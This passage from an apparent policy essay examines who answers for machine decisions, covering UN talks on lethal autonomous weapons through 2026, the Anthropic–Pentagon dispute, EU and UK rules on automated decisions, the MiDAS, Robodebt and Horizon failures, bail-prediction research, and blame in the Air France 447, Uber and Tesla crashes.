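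Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the gap argument into a condition for using a weapon. Under their tracing condition, an army should not use a weapon that nobody understands well enough to answer for. This does not close the gap completely, because a person who understands a weapon well can still be surprised by it. The condition also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, so an army could claim to meet it after a short training course. The tracking condition is easier to test, at least in part, because engineers can put tents beside dummy radars and count how often the drone attacks.

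In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the experts, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. That goes a little too far, because a commander who releases a weapon she does not control can still answer for releasing it. But she may be unable to explain why it killed one person rather than another, which the victims' relatives are likely to ask.

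### What the experts agreed, and what they cut

In 2023 the parties told the experts to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in the law of war. According to ThePrint, Russia and the United States replied that existing law was enough.

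The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that In den Bosch circulated for that year's talks, has a section on responsibility. It provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain "at all times responsible and accountable" under international law for their decisions about these weapons, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also requires states to ensure individual accountability and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. These requirements come closer to Bovens's definition than the 2019 principle does because they provide an investigator to ask questions, although that investigator works for the state that used the weapon.

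The United States and Russia sought changes to the wording in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States wanted to keep the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines, but to delete "and accountable" from the description of states and individuals, leaving only "responsible". It also wanted to turn the duty to investigate into a recommendation. Russia wanted to remove that duty because it considered it interference in domestic affairs.

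Türkiye supported the line about machines but objected to an unconditional duty to ensure individual accountability. Its delegate said that where a system attacks without human intervention, deciding which individual is criminally responsible remains "an evolving and not fully settled area of law". Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument in 2015, but it wanted to prohibit weapons that create such uncertainty, whereas Türkiye wanted to weaken the commitment to individual accountability. Because Türkiye opposed a treaty, its statement is strong evidence that campaigners did not invent the legal gap.

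Pakistan's delegate argued that a weapon must be traceable and explainable for individual accountability or an effective investigation to be possible after an attack. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, reported both statements and compared the June draft with the final report.

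Russia, India and Israel objected that such terms were unclear. The chair tried to save the passage by explaining its terms in a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. The experts adopted their report the next day. According to Hankyoreh 21, the report does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

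The experts also dropped from the draft a ban on using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The ban would have covered much of the gap Matthias described, because an army could not lawfully have used a weapon whose behaviour it could not foresee in the relevant respects. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and does not require an army to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States thought the ban repeated another paragraph. Austria answered that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

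The final report also changed the June draft's requirement of "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Pakistan and Portugal feared that the new order would allow a machine to exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the experts to attach "human" to both words. Pakistan had earlier defined judgement as deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, and control as being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. A commander who can judge but not stop an attack is less accountable when it goes wrong.

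The report does contain an agreed description of the weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target and kill people without intervention by a human operating the system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts involved may change from one attack to the next. This also complicates accountability, because the people responsible for the sensor that misread the bus may have had nothing to do with the weapon that hit it.

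Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it believed the text created no new obligations and that its references to control and judgement set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria later complained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch reached much the same conclusion in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

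### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

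The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them could block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four on Saturday morning. The parties agreed to spend up to two more years developing rules, and to leave open whether these would be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

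The compromise leaves the law as it was when Human Rights Watch wrote *Mind the Gap*. A binding treaty could change that without banning every autonomous weapon. It could require states to keep records that investigators can use, make reckless deployment a crime in every party's courts, or oblige states to pay for unlawful attacks without proof of anyone's fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed this kind of state liability in 2016, calling the unlawful acts "war torts". These measures would answer much of the legal argument, but they would not satisfy those who, like Sparrow, think that a just war requires somebody who deserves the blame.

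Some of the proposed rules do not depend on accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC 2026), and that ban would apply no matter who was accountable for the deaths.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where Russia or the United States could not block a text. Countries could then adopt stricter rules, but these would bind only the states that joined, and those that make the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

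### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, while diplomats were debating control over autonomous weapons, the Pentagon demanded that one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, let it use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability and oversight, and the Pentagon's objection was about who controls the use of a model once the government has bought it. Neither side argued mainly that nobody would answer for such weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that they lacked proper oversight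 and could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers. Earlier the same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

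The Pentagon's position partly resembles the authority argument, except that the rival decision-maker was a company. Voters can remove the president who appoints the defence secretary, but they cannot remove Amodei. This is a reason to leave military policy to officials, but not a reason for officials to leave the choice of targets to a model. If models became reliable enough and the army supervised them properly, Amodei would have no stated reason to withhold them, but Human Rights Watch could still ask who would stand trial for the rare mistake.

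## Automated decisions by governments and the right to a human, 1978–2026

Diplomats have tried and failed for more than a decade to ban machines that decide whom to kill, but France banned a more ordinary kind of machine decision in 1978. Four years earlier, *Le Monde* had revealed SAFARI, a plan to link the government's files on everyone in France using one identity number per person. The outcry led to a law on computing and civil liberties, the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978), published in the official gazette, JORF. It opens by requiring that computing serve every citizen.

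### From a French rule to a European one

Article 2 of the original law barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's behaviour. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

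The rule for courts comes close to the authority argument, since it applied however accurate the profile was. The rule for officials is weaker, because it required only that something besides the machine's result count. Article 3 addresses the reasons argument without a ban. Forty years later, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) still barred courts from basing such a decision on an automated personality assessment, and barred others only from relying on one alone.

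The European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended the weaker rule to all its member states. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if the decision rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate qualities such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". This is a version of Wiener's worry about people who hide behind machines, but the rule addresses it poorly. An official who approves whatever the computer proposes has abdicated his responsibilities, yet the decision may not count as solely automated because he took part in it.

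Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. So a bank that relies on either of these exceptions may let a program refuse a loan, but the applicant can insist that an employee look at her case.

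Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or merely a right to object, one of several controversies that De Cooman reviews in a commentary in French. A company has to comply with a ban even if nobody complains, but under a right to object it can automate everything and make exceptions only for the few people who know their rights and object.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice had its first chance to interpret the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused someone credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the logic behind the score and asked it to erase data. SCHUFA replied that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the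 decisions.

The CJEU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the National Law Review. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

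The ruling was a good answer to a common excuse. Each company could truthfully describe its own part as incomplete, which left the applicant with no one to question. The court looked at who had real authority over the outcome rather than who had signed the letter. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so it may be unclear whether the ruling covers a bank that overrules the score in one case out of twenty. It also left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception for scoring.

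### Britain drops most of the ban

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make most such decisions on any ordinary legal ground, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". It took effect on 5 February 2026. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026).

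The British definition improves on the old wording in one respect, because a clerk who approves every refusal unread no longer turns an automated decision into a human one. But a minister can declare by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful. A government that wants to automate its own decisions could therefore lower the standard for them, although it would have to do so publicly.

Under the ban, an organisation had to justify automation before introducing it, whereas now the person affected has to notice that something is wrong and ask for a human. This shift is reasonable if mistakes are rare and obvious and the human who responds can correct them.

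### The EU considers a smaller change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have stated when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have settled what "necessary for a contract" means. Currently, a bank might fail this test because an employee could have assessed the application instead. Under the proposal, that would not have mattered.

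EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EU's own privacy authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), were milder and asked for the changes to be clarified. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

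National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, moved in that direction. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of the article. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains its April draft, which kept a prohibition with limited exemptions but accepted the easier contract test. The Council's June draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still included that test.

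The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two can negotiate only after that. The old Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026. If the easier contract test becomes law, the bank in the loan case could automate its refusals without asking for consent, but the applicant would keep her right to a human.

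How much that right is worth depends on what the human can do. Three government failures, two of them outside Europe, give some evidence.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. The agency also laid off about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records. Claimants reported income weekly but employers reported wages quarterly, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages over its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March would appear to have lied.

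MiDAS sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, without explaining why they were suspected. One question asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and the answers they could choose included needing the money. People who did not reply within ten days or who picked an incriminating answer were found to have committed fraud. They had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

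When the agency later reviewed its findings, it determined that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS with no human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which employees had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the employees contributed. But employees looking at the same misleading figures still approved many wrong findings. An employee with time to telephone the employer could have cleared most of these people in a few minutes, but the agency had bought the program so that it would need fewer such employees.

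The state replaced the agency's director in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, nearly nine years after the agency's actions began, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for violating their right to due process. By then some claimants had gone bankrupt. The state agreed to pay a further $20 million, and the public bore the cost of both payments.

### Robodebt in Australia

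Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly, and receives a benefit of A$530 a fortnight. The calculation goes wrong as follows:

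1. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000.
2. Averaging gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no job.
3. Under rules like those of the time, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 reduces it by 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60.
4. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to have received 13 × 522.60, or about A$6,800, too much.

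The law required the government to calculate benefits fortnight by fortnight and to prove any debt, but in practice the department made recipients disprove it. A recipient who owed nothing would need payslips to show it, perhaps from an employer that had closed years before.

At its height, the scheme handled about 20,000 discrepancies a week, about as many as officers had previously looked into in a year. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

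A requirement to obtain payslips would have prevented this, whether a person or a machine did the calculation. Requiring an officer to approve each debt would not have prevented it if the officer had checked only the arithmetic, which was correct. Officers had sometimes used averaging themselves before the scheme began.

Australian law had also long contained something like the reversed IBM slogan. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary. This made it clear who was formally responsible, but for four years it had little effect. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts in 2017, but the rulings were not published, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The government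 did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

More people answered for Robodebt than for MiDAS. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes questioned ministers and officials in public and reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of departments, had between them broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It had no jurisdiction over ministers and could not punish people who had already left. The government paid A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

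### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon system recorded transactions at thousands of branches but made no decisions. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. The computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built Horizon, and branches began using it in 1999.

Faults in the software made accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. In one fault, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a transfer of cash to another branch. If she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer again. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, sent out £8,000 that the system recorded four times, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu's engineers could also alter branch records remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

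Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon's records. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. A change in English criminal law made these prosecutions easier to win. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

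The presumption is sensible for a watch or a speedometer. But the evidence of Horizon's faults was in logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a defendant needed some evidence before she could persuade a judge to order them to disclose it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's errors and did not get what she needed. In 2010, while she was pregnant, a court sent her to prison for stealing £74,000 that had never been missing.

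In these cases, auditors, investigators, prosecutors, juries and judges all had to agree before anyone went to prison. Subpostmasters also had to confirm their own accounts to continue trading. Some who could not explain a shortfall signed anyway, and their signatures mainly helped the Post Office, which prosecuted them for false accounting. Article 22 would not have helped them either, since a jury's verdict is not an automated decision.

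Having a court examine the machine did help. Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained faults capable of causing the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Taxpayers have since paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The former chief executive, Paula Vennells, lost an honour. The police opened a criminal investigation, but by the end of 2025 they had charged nobody from the Post Office or Fujitsu. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

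### Citron's argument from due process

The American law professor Danielle Citron had anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008), where she argued that automation had undermined two protections in American law. When the government deprives someone of something, it must give notice of its reasons and a chance to be heard. When an agency makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Software that decides benefits claims both rules on individual cases and makes general rules, because whoever translates the law into code also interprets it, and any mistranslation becomes a new rule that nobody announced.

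Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, which began operating in 2004. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. For instance, it refused food stamps to people with drug convictions whom state law did not exclude.

Citron cited research showing that people defer to computers, and she did not conclude that a person should make each decision. She proposed that systems record the rules they applied in each case, that officials hearing appeals explain in detail why they rely on a computer's result, and that agencies test their programs and publish the code. She also revised the calculation that American courts use to decide how much procedure is due. Courts compare the value of an extra safeguard in the individual case with its cost to the government, but a test of a program, though it may be expensive, protects everyone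 whose case the program will ever handle.

The MiDAS case supports her argument almost completely. A notice stating that the agency had averaged a quarter's wages would have told people what to contest, and a trial run on a few hundred settled cases would have exposed the fault. Robodebt shows a limit to hearings, because some recipients won theirs and had their own debts cancelled, but the government kept using the method. Horizon's victims had the fullest hearing the law offers and still lost, because the court started from the assumption that the computer was reliable.

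Citron's arguments about testing and disclosure have held up better than her argument about individual hearings. This matters for the British reform, whose safeguards mostly help people who already suspect a mistake. The reform lets them complain to a human, but it does not by itself give that human the power to stop the program, or require anyone to apply the outcome of one complaint to the next 400,000 people.

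### Davies on decisions that belong to nobody

Davies, the economist who had trouble tracing the IBM slogan, offers an explanation of why such schemes last so long. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) he describes an "accountability sink", an arrangement in which a rule or system makes the decision and the person who delivers it cannot change it. In one of his examples, which involved no computer, the airline KLM put 440 squirrels through an industrial shredder at Amsterdam airport in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following government instructions that were not written for shipments of live squirrels.

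Davies's central principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An angry traveller at an airport desk is talking to someone who cannot change the airline's policy, and she never meets the people who can. The organisation therefore loses the information it needs to correct itself. This may suit its managers, but Davies thinks it can happen without anyone planning it.

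The account fits the lower levels of all three organisations. A call-centre worker could not exempt a caller from averaging, and Post Office helpline staff could only tell a subpostmaster to make good the loss. The account also improves on the simple excuse argument, which applies only when someone knowingly uses the machine as an excuse.

Davies's account fits the top of these organisations less well. By his principle, whoever could have stopped Robodebt was accountable for it, and the royal commission had little trouble finding such people. They had received legal advice, and some had avoided asking for more. Post Office executives could have halted the prosecutions when they learned of faults. These organisations made it hard for victims to reach the people responsible, but inquiries with the power to demand documents eventually reached them. The evidence therefore counts against the stronger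 claim that nobody was to blame. It also gives little support to the gap argument, because none of the three systems learned, and none behaved in a way that its owners could not have discovered.

Automation also made the debts easier to challenge in one way. Robodebt had used the same calculation for everyone, so one concession in court undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. If individual officers had raised those debts on hunches, each person would have needed a separate case.

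### The case for using the algorithm

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues used this kind of difference to defend algorithms in general in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argued that it is very hard to find out why a person made a decision. A manager accused of passing over women can give a respectable reason for each case, and may even believe it. With an algorithm, an investigator can ask what its designers told it to predict, which data they used, and what information they let it consider. She can also change one fact about an applicant and rerun the program to see whether the answer changes. No one can repeat a judge's decision this way, because the judge will remember the first case and may be tired the second time.

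A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues provided an example in their study of a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted medical costs to estimate need. Since hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it underestimated Black patients' need. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An investigator could hardly have measured the same bias so precisely in hundreds of doctors, let alone removed it.

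The argument depends on outsiders being able to inspect the algorithm, as Kleinberg and his colleagues acknowledge. They want the law to require organisations to keep their data and designs so that investigators can examine them. Without such access, an algorithm has no advantage over a judge, who has to sit in open court. SCHUFA treated its formula as a trade secret, and the Post Office resisted handing over Horizon's error logs.

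Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues also estimated what is lost by leaving a decision to people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) examined 758,027 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program on some of the cases to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's record and age, then tested it on other cases.

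The judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those missed a court date. They released nearly half of the people whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The researchers calculated that using the program could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. A 41.9% cut would mean jailing about 153 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 264.

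Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come back to court. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and chance largely determines who gets which judge. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and had the program choose the riskiest to jail until the total jailed matched that of a stricter judge. The program still did better than the stricter judges, including in versions that jailed a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

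The largest figures also depend on assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Judges may have noticed things in the courtroom that were not in the file, although the study suggests that these misled them more often than they helped. A judge may also care about aims that the program did not include, such as helping a defendant keep her job. The study was also a simulation, and the effects were small when Kentucky required judges to consult a simpler risk score in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only a little and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

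Even if the true gain is half the estimate, insisting on human judgement keeps thousands of people in jail who need not be there. A defendant who loses her flat while she waits for trial gains little from knowing that a person made the mistake. Anyone who agrees with the French legislators of 1978, or with Weizenbaum about judges, has to justify these detentions.

The program's accuracy does not settle what a court owes her, though. She can ask a judge to hear why her last missed court date was the hospital's fault, and the prediction may not account for that. This objection applies to people the program would jail and hardly at all to those it would release, who have no need to contest the decision. A state could let the program order releases but require a judge to hear the case before jailing anyone. Most of the 41.9% consists of people whom judges jailed and the program would have released,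 so this arrangement could keep much of the benefit. It would still break the French rule for courts, which also covers decisions in a defendant's favour.

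## The people who supervise machines and the blame they take, 2016–2026

The usual answer to the accountability objection is to keep a person in charge. One version lets a program release defendants but has a judge decide whom to jail. Keeping a person in charge restores accountability only if that person can understand what the machine is doing and change the outcome. Otherwise a court has someone to punish, but the people who designed the system may never have to explain it.

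### Air France Flight 447

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect a machine by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had only limited power to prevent. The technology keeps its good reputation and the nearest human appears to be at fault, even if nobody planned it.

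One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. As she describes it, the computers and the pilots failed together:

1. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the computers handed control to the pilots and stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up.
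2. One of the junior pilots pulled his stick back, which raised the nose. A voice announced a stall. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he kept pulling.
3. The other pilot pushed his own stick forward. The two sticks gave no physical feedback, so neither man could feel what the other was doing.
4. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake.

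Air France Flight 447 hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after its airspeed sensors froze. French investigators listed poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish thinks the rules encourage this. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, so the fault could only be the pilots'. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and they lose skills they rarely use. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses that largely flew themselves. Elish credits automation with making flying much safer and does not conclude that airlines should remove it.

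The pilots made a serious mistake, and for part of those four minutes they could have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose. The case therefore supports the claim that people who blamed only the pilots overlooked others who had had months to prevent the crash, but not the stronger claim that the pilots were blameless.

A French court has since agreed, convicting Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023 because it found errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal (2026) held that Airbus had underrated the danger of frozen tubes, delayed telling airlines about it, and failed to provide a message explaining the fault to the crew in the first seconds. It also held that Air France had not trained its pilots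 for the situation, although its crews had reported similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

The court may have overcorrected. It called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), although it had listed each of their faults as contributing only indirectly. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and noted that the public prosecutor had taken the opposite view. If the conviction stands, it will show that blame can eventually move from the operators to the organisations behind them. But the conviction took almost 17 years, and each company was fined €225,000, the legal maximum, which is less than €1,000 per death.

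### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead.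 Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up one second before the car hit Herzberg.

Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that the programme was only playing on the seat beside her while she read Uber's work messages on another phone (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

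But the NTSB also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it filmed them but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. If such distraction is typical, Uber should have planned for it.

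That does not excuse Vasquez, because she could have put her phones away. Nissenbaum's point about the Therac-25 also applies here, since blaming Uber need not reduce Vasquez's share of the blame. Her case may be a moral crumple zone because of how prosecutors treated her and Uber.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that once Uber had put her in the car alone, it was "not a question of if but when".

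Uber faced some consequences. It paid Herzberg's family a settlement and brought back the second operator and the Volvo's braking system, and Arizona's governor banned its tests in the state. The NTSB questioned the company thoroughly, but the agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The public therefore learned in detail what Uber had done wrong, but not why the prosecutor thought none of it could be a crime.

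### A jury divides the blame

A jury in Miami assigned each side a percentage of the blame for a similar mixture of failures. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

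McGee accepted the blame at once, telling the police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down" (WYSU, 2025). He later settled with the victims. Tesla agreed that he alone was at fault and argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. This was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash.

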